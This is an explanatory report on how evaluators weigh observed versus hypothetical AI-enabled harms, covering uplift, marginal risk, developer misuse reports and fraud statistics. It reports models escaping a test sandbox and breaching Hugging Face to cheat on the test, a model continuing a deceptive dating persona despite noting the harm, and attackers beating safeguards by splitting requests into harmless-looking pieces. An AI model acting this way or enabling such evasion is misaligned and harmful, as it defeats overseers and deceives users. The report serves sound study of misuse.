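# Observed and hypothetical AI-enabled harms: how unequal evidence shapes what evaluators test

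## What amplified and novel harms are, and why they leave different evidence

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code, answer technical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. People with bad intentions can use those abilities too, so the companies that build the strongest models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and some academic and non-profit groups. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Nobody can test for every harm, so someone has to choose which ones to test for, and the evidence is far better for some than for others.

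An amplified harm is one that existed before AI and that AI makes more frequent, easier to cause or more severe. Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are a clear example. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts that people made such images with Photoshop for years, and that by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. Later, anyone could download an image generator and retrain it on pictures of a particular person. Once somebody shared the retrained model, people with no editing skill could use it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, also calls this an old problem and reports that recorded incidents surged as "nudify" apps spread.

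A novel harm is one that the actor could not have caused without AI. The usual example is a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen whose makers could not have created it with only a library and a search engine. Nobody has recorded such an event, but developers plan for it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

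Whether a harm is amplified or novel depends on what the actor could do without AI. A state laboratory full of virologists could already do much of what the novice could not, so the same model would amplify the laboratory's capacity for harm and give the novice a new one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder already built (money, expertise, materials, access), and AI adds some of the missing rungs.

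Developers' documents often say "net new" where they mean something close to novel, but the fit is loose. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if nobody could achieve it with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Read literally, that lets in an old harm that has become cheap enough. The company also separates High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which open a route with no ready precedent. The novice with a known pathogen falls under High, because the pathogen is known, even though the harm is entirely new for the novice. (The wording may not last: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way.)

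### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. In 2023, Soice and colleagues gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a chatbot, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave instructions for making them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press. But Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that the researchers had not checked whether the chatbot did any better than Google. The exercise therefore demonstrated what the chatbot could do but did not measure uplift.

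Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, uses "uplift" a little differently in its September threat report, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This is harder to determine than uplift in an experiment, where half the participants can be given no AI for comparison. An investigator who has caught one criminal must guess what that person would have managed without Claude.

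Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and already released models allow. The idea appeared in a 2023 policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues, which urged people, according to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), to judge open models against closed models or against technology that already existed. Kapoor and colleagues then turned it into a procedure for open-weight models, i.e. models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their analyst goes through six steps:

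1. Name the threat, the likely actors and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, against these steps and found six incomplete. They said the incomplete studies could not, on their own, establish that open models had increased the risk to society, but that this did not make the studies wrong.

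Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images, relative to a baseline that included Photoshop. They judged it low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models. Under the sixth step, they stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra is a closed model and the 2024 rating concerned open ones, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the assumption looks much weaker than it did. To their credit, Kapoor and colleagues stated it explicitly, so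 readers can see which assumption to question.

A model can provide large uplift while adding little marginal risk. If a new model helps a novice far more than a search engine does, but an equally strong model has been free to download for a year, releasing the new one adds almost no risk. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the help from successive models adds up. An analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor can find a small increase every time and miss the total increase.

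### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein, writing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Sastry, writing from OpenAI, sort the evidence about malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Testing plausibility means checking whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. The main method is red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary. For a biological weapon, they would list the skills required, define success, and try to get the model to achieve it. They don't have to elicit the harmful ability itself, because a model that can design new harmless chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. Failing to elicit an ability is much weaker evidence than succeeding, since a better prompt, an extra tool or more retries might have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem,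 and more testing reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job, and whether it beats the alternatives. They use exam-like benchmarks, cost models and experiments, including controlled trials of uplift. Some experiments closely resemble real misuse. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent letters to 7,132 state legislators in the United States, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. That is fairly direct evidence about the risk of faked public opinion. Researchers can't ethically release an AI-designed pathogen to see whether it works, so they substitute a proxy task, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, and then argue about how close the resemblance is.

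Observed use is evidence that people have used the system for the harmful purpose. It comes from developers who monitor their own services, from journalists and other outside investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry say investigators should establish how the system is used, by whom and how often, because expectations about all three go wrong. Their example is from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide.

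Amplified harms usually reach this last stage. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that relies on press reports, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year, by Hoffmann's count. The criminals, victims and channels existed before AI, and often so did the police units and reporters who track them. Novel harms usually stop at the performance stage. CSIS gives a physical reason for this in biology, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, whereas a cyberattack happens entirely in a medium where models already operate. Researchers cannot ethically test the last step, and real attacks have not provided the missing observations.

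Biology is no longer a clean example, though. Anthropic's September 2026 report included five biology cases, which the Hindustan Times described in *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. In one of them, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed looking for mutations that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be certain of the research's ultimate purpose. The case documents an attempted use but no harm, and most of the rungs on the ladder lie between the two.

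The three stages also leave out how bad the harm would be. In its short summary, CSET says the framework covers likelihood and leaves severity to other research. This is a reasonable division of labour, but a harm that has reached observed use is only better documented than one that has not, and it may be much less serious.

### "Amplified" is not the same as "observed"

The distinction between amplified and novel harms is separate from the one between observed and hypothetical harms, although amplified harms often come with records and novel ones often don't. The first distinction depends on what the actor could have done without AI, and the second on what someone else saw. Both amplified and novel harms can therefore be either observed or hypothetical.

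| | Someone has documented it | Nobody has documented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Amplified** | Users of "nudify" apps make sexual images of real people; the AI Incident Database holds dozens of such incidents | A fraudster writes messages with an open-weight model on a private laptop; the victim reports the loss, and nobody learns that AI played a part |
| **Novel** | A criminal with only basic coding skills sells AI-generated ransomware | People with no training in virology start a pandemic with an engineered pathogen |

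The fraudster in this example is hypothetical, because a documented case would count as an observed harm, but the conditions are ordinary. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of an open model does not, by default, observe what people do with it, and that monitoring is hardest when the model runs on the user's own machine. Statistics may well include the fraud without recording that AI was used. Hoffmann adds a reason to distrust the record of observed harms as well. Because the database relies on journalism, it overrepresents harms that attract attention, and it omits those that never take the form of an incident, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education.

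The ransomware comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), and its place in the table is debatable. Writing ransomware was new for this seller, who was apparently unable to do it on his own, but he could have bought it, since criminals have long sold it to one another. For his customers and their victims, he was just one more supplier. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's 2026 report, AI has erased the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, there should be many such cases, where what is new for the offender is already familiar to everyone else.

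A more unusual candidate for the same cell is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Computer intrusion is an old harm, but this case is hard to classify as "amplified" because no person set out to commit it.

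Classifying attacks by known techniques can make novel harms hard to recognise. Security teams use ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto it, and every one fitted a category. But ATT&CK had no category for the behaviour that set the most dangerous actors apart, such as letting an AI direct a whole attack without human intervention. When a new kind of attack is recorded as a set of familiar techniques, it can be fully documented without appearing new.

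### Why rare harms leave no statistics

The novel harms that developers worry about most are missing from the statistics because they are rare, not because they are novel. If thousands of unskilled people began selling ransomware, someone would soon publish a count. The rarity is partly a result of selection. OpenAI reserves its framework for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and events of that size happen too rarely to produce useful counts.

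Suppose that events of some kind occur independently at a steady average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To exclude a rate at 95% confidence, this probability must fall below 0.05, which requires λT to exceed about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So T years without an event exclude only rates above roughly 3/T per year. Three years without an event therefore set an upper limit of about one event a year, which is extremely high for a catastrophe. Even if engineered pandemics occurred every thirteen months on average, the chance of seeing none in three years would be more than 5%.

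Suppose an event happened once a century on average before AI made it ten times as likely. The middle row of the table shows this case.

| Average rate | No event in 3 years | No event in 10 years | No event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a century | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| One a decade | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| One a year | 0.05 | less than 0.001 | practically 0 |

Three years without an event have a probability of 0.97 if AI has not changed the risk and 0.74 if it has multiplied the risk by ten, so they are likely either way. Someone who began by giving the tenfold increase a 50% chance should lower that estimate only to 43% after those three years. It would take about thirty years without an event to rule out the higher rate at the usual 95% confidence level. An event within the three years would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to about 90%.

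Even this calculation overstates how informative the record is, because it assumes a steady rate. Models change every few months, and years without an incident under weak models are poor evidence about strong ones. If only the last year counts, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90.

Changes in a common harm are easier to detect. If 10,000 cases of some fraud were recorded in a year, chance alone would move the total by around 100 in either direction, so a rise of 500 would stand out within twelve months. Real fraud figures vary more than this simple model predicts, because one gang can produce hundreds of cases and reporting habits shift, and a rise would not show how much of it AI caused. Still, the rise would give people some evidence to argue about, whereas a count of zero for the once-a-century event is compatible with almost any view of AI they already held.

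A developer who waits for incident counts before acting on rare catastrophes will therefore not act until one occurs. OpenAI acknowledges a similar point in a footnote, which says that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that for net-new risks the company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. The evidence for those safeguards has to come from proxy tasks and expert judgement, which can overstate or understate the risk.

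It is harder to say whether this imbalance distorts what evaluators choose to test, and if so, whether it pulls them toward harms they can count or harms they can only imagine. They might drift toward harms with good records because of the streetlight effect (looking where measurement is easy) or the McNamara fallacy (treating what one cannot count as unimportant). But OpenAI requires every capability it tracks most closely to be measurable, by which it means that someone can build a test that follows the potential for harm, and such a test doesn't need a record of past incidents. One can write a virology exam without any engineered pandemics to count, whereas it is less clear what an exam for fraud would contain, even though fraud has thousands of victims. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with the capabilities of models, and that many incidents involve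 simple single-purpose systems, which frontier capability tests would presumably miss.

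## Misuse reports from AI developers and security teams

The companies that run the strongest models can read what their users type, so they sometimes see malicious use before any victim, journalist or police force does. Some publish part of what they find in misuse reports, also called threat-intelligence reports. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted over 40 networks in total. Anthropic published three reports in 2025 and another in September 2026. These reports are probably the best evidence of observed use, but a case passes through several stages of selection before anyone outside the company hears of it.

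### From a flagged request to a published case

In one of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software. The group had programmes for a guided rocket and two kinds of missile.

The first stage is detection, where companies miss misuse that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others, because the members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another case, an Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after breaking the job into harmless-looking pieces. Some cases begin with an outside tip rather than a flagged request. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, alerted Anthropic to a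 propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then look for linked accounts and try to work out who the users are and what they want. They see only what passes through the model. Anthropic says it had limited visibility into the Yemeni programme as a whole, and it learned that a test firing had failed mainly because the users came back within hours to ask why. If the test had succeeded, the users might have asked nothing, and the investigators could have missed it. Anthropic also says it cannot see what happens in influence operations after the content is published.

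Once a company has banned someone, it often can't tell whether that person has given up, opened a new account or moved to a model on their own computer. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

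Finally, the reporting organisation decides what to publish. Anthropic chooses the most notable and novel cases and summarises them, so readers don't see the ordinary cases or most of the underlying conversations. There are decent reasons to leave out some details, since a full transcript could teach others the method and naming a suspect could ruin an innocent person.

### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

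Anthropic reports on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). It says the cases "aren't typical misuse".

The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which the company attributes partly to stronger safeguards. This explanation has some support. Anthropic says staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But the general public has no access to Mythos, so few people could have misused it, and a company can only report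 the misuse it has found.

In the main espionage case, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Spies have long written their own malware, used it until security companies learned to recognise it, and then started again. This group automated that cycle with AI agents, which checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Other automated workflows set up phishing sites and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while the human operators mostly adjusted the workflows.

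Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to see here, since the agents rebuilt the malware without waiting for a programmer. The number of targets and the volume of data give some idea of scale. Depth is harder to judge, although Anthropic writes of attackers working across a "broader and deeper surface area". A state espionage service could presumably have done much of this without AI, with more staff and time. Anthropic says only that such attackers can outrun defenders "at least in theory".

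The cyber operations Anthropic describes are amplified harms, as defined in the previous section. Anthropic says that none of them depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly reduced the labour they took. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

In the fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to write as most of the people on them. Users bought coins to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, with Claude producing about 2.36 million messages. Roughly one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, which made the apps look authentic.

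Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception, although the studio's instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. In a few sampled conversations, including some with users who had mentioned serious illness or distress, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character. The 25,000 are people who talked to a persona. Some may have spent nothing and others a great deal, so the number doesn't measure how much they lost.

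### The 832 banned accounts

A larger sample gives some protection against being misled by a few striking stories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced the 13,873 observations mentioned in the previous section. Of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned in that year, they included only those with enough detail to map.

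According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the most common use of AI was preparing attacks by writing malware, which 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Four in five of all the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. That share may partly reflect how the researchers chose the accounts, since a coding agent leaves a long trail of commands and a chat may leave very little.

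Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three parts:

- the threat profile of the person or group,
- the model's contribution to the harm they requested,
- the observed or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs instead, because they want someone who has built working malware to receive a score above zero even if no victim is known. The resulting score measures how concerning a case is but, as they acknowledge, doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can therefore reach "medium risk" without having harmed anyone.

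The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but the rise could have other causes.

Better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of riskier accounts, as Guru and colleagues concede. There were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. If the attackers had not changed at all, a riskier account's chance of being caught and documented, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to rise by a factor of about 2.5. That is a large increase for six months, but it is possible because a company that learns to recognise one kind of intrusion may catch many similar accounts at once.

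A change in the scoring formula is less likely, because Guru and colleagues devised the score for this study and presumably applied the same formula to the whole year. But the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers and its internal intelligence, and either may have improved during that time. The cut-off between low and medium risk may also exaggerate the change. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations in the average is enough to move the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. With a standard deviation of ten points, that would be an increase of six points out of a hundred.

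The best evidence that attackers changed their behaviour is in the techniques they used. Account discovery, which usually happens after a break-in, rose by 8.9%, while phishing, a common way to get in, fell by 8.6%. These figures depend less on the scoring formula than the risk scores do. But Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Such a modest change is unlikely to explain the whole jump in risk.

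Stronger models may account for some of the remaining increase. The model's contribution is one of the three parts of the score, so an attacker with the same skills and aims would score higher after switching to a stronger version of Claude. That would be a real increase in risk. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Anthropic could test the effect of detection by running its newer detection tools on activity from the first six months and scoring what they find. Separating the explanations will probably get harder, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk actors, and next year's sample should contain more of them even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

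### What the other companies count

OpenAI's cases overlap with Anthropic's, but the mix is different. The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, cover romance scams, other fraud, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes one scam in which a group in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, then persuaded them to make increasingly large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scheme could be defrauding hundreds of people a month. This figure is closer to a measure of harm than Anthropic's 25,000 conversations, but it is an estimate, and some victims might have lost the money even without ChatGPT.

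OpenAI has also published individual cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes one from August 2026, involving scams in the Cambodian town of Poipet that ranged from fake romances to police impersonation. Paganini's (2026) *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes another from the same month, in which Russian accounts promoted a bogus index of national "sovereignty".

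The October 2026 case is the most instructive because the operation was serious but AI seems to have played a small part in it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian group that secretly ran a research centre in Latin America. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a scale for the reach of influence campaigns, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. By contrast, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Hardly anyone seems to have engaged with them, and Anthropic put the operation in Category 2, so ranking the two operations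 by AI output would put the less important one first.

The figures the two companies publish therefore measure quite different things:

| Source | What it counts | Figure | What it would take to interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Networks disrupted and reported | Over 40 since February 2024 | The number of networks that OpenAI missed |
| Guru and colleagues | Banned accounts with detailed records | 832 in a year | The number of all banned accounts, and of undetected ones |
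| Anthropic | People who talked to fake dating personas | At least 25,000 in two weeks | How many paid, and how much |
| Infobae, citing OpenAI | Estimated victims of one dating scam | Hundreds a month | How many would have lost money without AI |
| Bot Mutiny, citing OpenAI | Articles that an Iranian operation placed under false names | Almost 100 | How many people read them |

Nobody can add up the figures in these reports, and none of them is a rate. To measure how common misuse is, a company would have to divide the number of cases by a total, such as all users or all conversations in a random sample. Anthropic came close once, when it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is better evidence of the base rate than any number of selected cases, and it suggests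 that companies could do the same for fraud or malware.

Google and Microsoft also protect email, devices and networks, so they can investigate attacks from the victim's side. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on how the Russian espionage group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Earlier in the year, Google published a tracker of attempts to distil models. Anthropic cites both in support of its own findings. Investigators who start from a victim's network can often establish what the attacker stole without learning whether AI helped, while a developer may know exactly how AI helped but not what the attacker took. Investigators and developers would learn more by combining both kinds of record for the same attack.

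No single developer sees all of an attacker's AI use either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The dating studio did this, using Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for the pictures and suggested replies. One operation could therefore appear in the record two or three times if each developer published its own case, or not at all if each saw too little to become suspicious.

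### How far to trust them

Companies choose novel cases for their reports, so the reports are a poor guide to what is common. In September, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described. Yet most of the 832 accounts, which cover an earlier, overlapping period, used AI to write malware, and few used it inside a victim's network. Criminals may have changed their methods very quickly, but much of the difference must come from choosing striking cases. OpenAI's October 2025 report also describes less dramatic misuse, in which criminals used AI to make their old routines more efficient instead of building new ones around it.

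A company can fairly publish these cases as warnings without conducting a survey. One well-documented case is enough to prove that attackers can do something, and defenders would rather hear about a new method while it is still rare. But such cases aren't enough to support claims that AI use is becoming more autonomous or more widespread, and Anthropic makes both claims.

Commercial interest could bias a report in either direction. An account of how Claude helped run an espionage campaign also advertises Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's most exact figures concern harm to its own business. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, and says they were all part of an effort to copy Claude. Some of this precision has an innocent explanation, since the copying happens on Anthropic's own service, where the company can count every request.

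Anthropic also publishes findings that reflect badly on it. It admits that its safeguards allowed many requests to build surveillance software for Iranian security agencies, and that a consultant used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such admissions deserve more trust than claims of success, although the company still chooses which failures to disclose.

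The lack of outside verification is harder to answer. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) calls the uses "allegedly malicious" and attributes the claims to Anthropic. Outsiders can check some of these claims because Anthropic publishes technical traces such as web domains and network addresses. It also says that All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the operation in the Central African Republic. Such checks can establish that an operation existed and who ran it, but not what Claude contributed, because that evidence is in private conversation logs. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic about the uplift, the claim that matters most for measuring AI's effect. An independent auditor with access to a random sample of the logs could check that claim without making the conversations public.

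### The queries that OpenAI did not report

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, published on 25 July 2026, into misuse that OpenAI had not disclosed. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, even high school biology students could follow. OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities.

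How alarming this is depends partly on whether the instructions would have worked, and accounts of them differ. As The Decoder reports it, the employees' remark was about how easy the guides were to follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls the answers "workable". An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) calls them "detailed and accurate". Clear instructions can still be wrong, and someone with correct ones would still have to do the laboratory work. We also can't tell from the number of people who asked how many were serious, since some were probably curious or testing the filters.

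OpenAI was not legally required to report the incidents, according to The Decoder, so the company could decide whether to tell the police. It seldom did so in other cases of possible violence either. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal story, reports 15 to 30 referrals in a typical year. Some employees pushed for more referrals, and the legal team argued for users' privacy.

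There are good arguments both for and against requiring AI companies to report alarming chats to the police. Police can do things a company reading chats cannot, such as interview a suspect, search a house or discover that the person has been buying castor beans, the source of ricin. But most people who type an alarming question have probably planned nothing, and a duty to report all of them would put many innocent people under investigation. It might also drive people who are planning an attack to models that nobody monitors. A narrower duty could, for instance, require companies to report only people who persist after a refusal and mention getting hold of materials, or to give a regulator regular totals without names. Totals would do little to stop a particular attacker, but they would give researchers the counts they now lack.

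The earlier lack of published cases made the biological threat look more hypothetical than it did to some of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's February 2026 report included no case studies concerning biology, although the queries described by the Journal had reportedly been arriving since the previous summer. When Anthropic published five biological cases in September, it said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of such misuse on its own platform.

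## Fraud and cybercrime statistics, and AI's share of them

Misuse reports start from what offenders typed into a model, whereas crime statistics start from victims and so also cover offenders who used an unmonitored model or none at all. Fraud is the usual example of a harm with good records, but its many records contain much less about AI than one might expect.

Two of the most useful series are American. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public and gives its latest totals in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, keeps a database of fraud reports called Consumer Sentinel. In Britain, UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, collects its members' cases for its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a sample of people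 in England and Wales about the crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported.

| Series | What it counts | Latest figure | Change in a year | Information on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime and the losses in them | 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in 2025 | Losses up 26% | A tag for complaints that mention AI |
| FTC | Losses that consumers report to it and to its partners | About $16 billion in 2025 | Losses up about 25% | Published breakdowns cover scam type, contact method and payment method |
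| UK Finance | Accounts and cards that lost money | 4.06 million cases and £1.28 billion in 2025 | Cases up 11%, losses up 4% | Breakdowns cover scam type, payment method and where the scam began |
| ONS | Frauds against people in households, estimated from interviews | 4.5 million in the year to June 2026 | Incidents up 11% | None |

Adding these totals together would be misleading because they can overlap and count cases differently. The FTC takes in reports from other law enforcement agencies, so a victim who complained to the FBI may appear in both American series. UK Finance counts a person with two defrauded cards as two cases. Typical losses also differ widely. In an earlier bulletin, for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that 70% of frauds with a financial loss cost the victim less than £250, while the average loss per complaint to the FBI was $20,699. Presumably, people don't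 report small card frauds to the FBI when their bank has already refunded them.

The trends differ too. Losses reported to the FBI tripled between 2021 and 2025, from $6.9 billion to $20.9 billion, while UK Finance's total fell from £1.31 billion to £1.28 billion, even before adjusting for inflation. Criminals can use the same AI models against victims in either country, so AI alone can't explain the difference. Some of it probably comes from what each total covers, since more than half of the losses reported to the FBI involve cryptocurrency and UK Finance counts what its member firms report. British banks may also be better at stopping fraudulent payments.

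Statistics on other cybercrime are weaker. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware in 2025, with losses of only $32 million. The loss figure leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss. The ONS estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses, in the year to June 2026, which was 23% more than a year earlier but 54% less than in the year to March 2017.

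### What the FBI's AI tag counts

The FBI tagged 22,364 (2.2%) of the 2025 complaints as AI-related. They accounted for $893 million in losses, 4.3% of the total. A complaint gets the tag if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI did not record the tag in 2023 or 2024, at least in its figures for people over 60, so the data can't yet show a trend.

The tag can err in both directions. Someone who chatted for weeks with a program and took it for a person has no reason to mention AI. Someone who put their savings into a fake fund that advertised an AI trading system might well mention it, even if the criminals used no AI. The second error could matter a lot, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the tagged losses.

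| Type of crime | Complaints | Tagged as AI-related | Share of complaints tagged | Share of losses tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

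The phishing row is the least believable as a measure of AI use. A chatbot can write a phishing email in seconds, yet only about one phishing complaint in 240 mentions AI. The recipient can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. A cloned voice or an odd-looking video gives a victim something to notice, so the AI tag probably depends more on what victims can detect than on how often criminals use AI.

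The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

Tagged complaints have an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average, mostly because a large share of them involve investment fraud, where losses are high anyway. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for tagged complaints and about $118,500 for all complaints. In romance fraud, tagged complaints have a lower average loss than complaints overall, $30,400 compared with $40,100.

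### Other causes of the rise

Fraud was growing quickly before criminals had chatbots. The FBI recorded losses of $17.8 million in 2001, $4.2 billion in 2020 and $10.3 billion in 2022. ChatGPT can have contributed almost nothing to the increase between 2020 and 2022, because OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022.

Cryptocurrency gave criminals a new way to receive money, and organised crime built an industry around it. The FBI puts 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion and says the criminals are largely enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. These enterprises already have people to write their messages, so if they replace half of those workers with a chatbot, their profits may rise without their defrauding more people.

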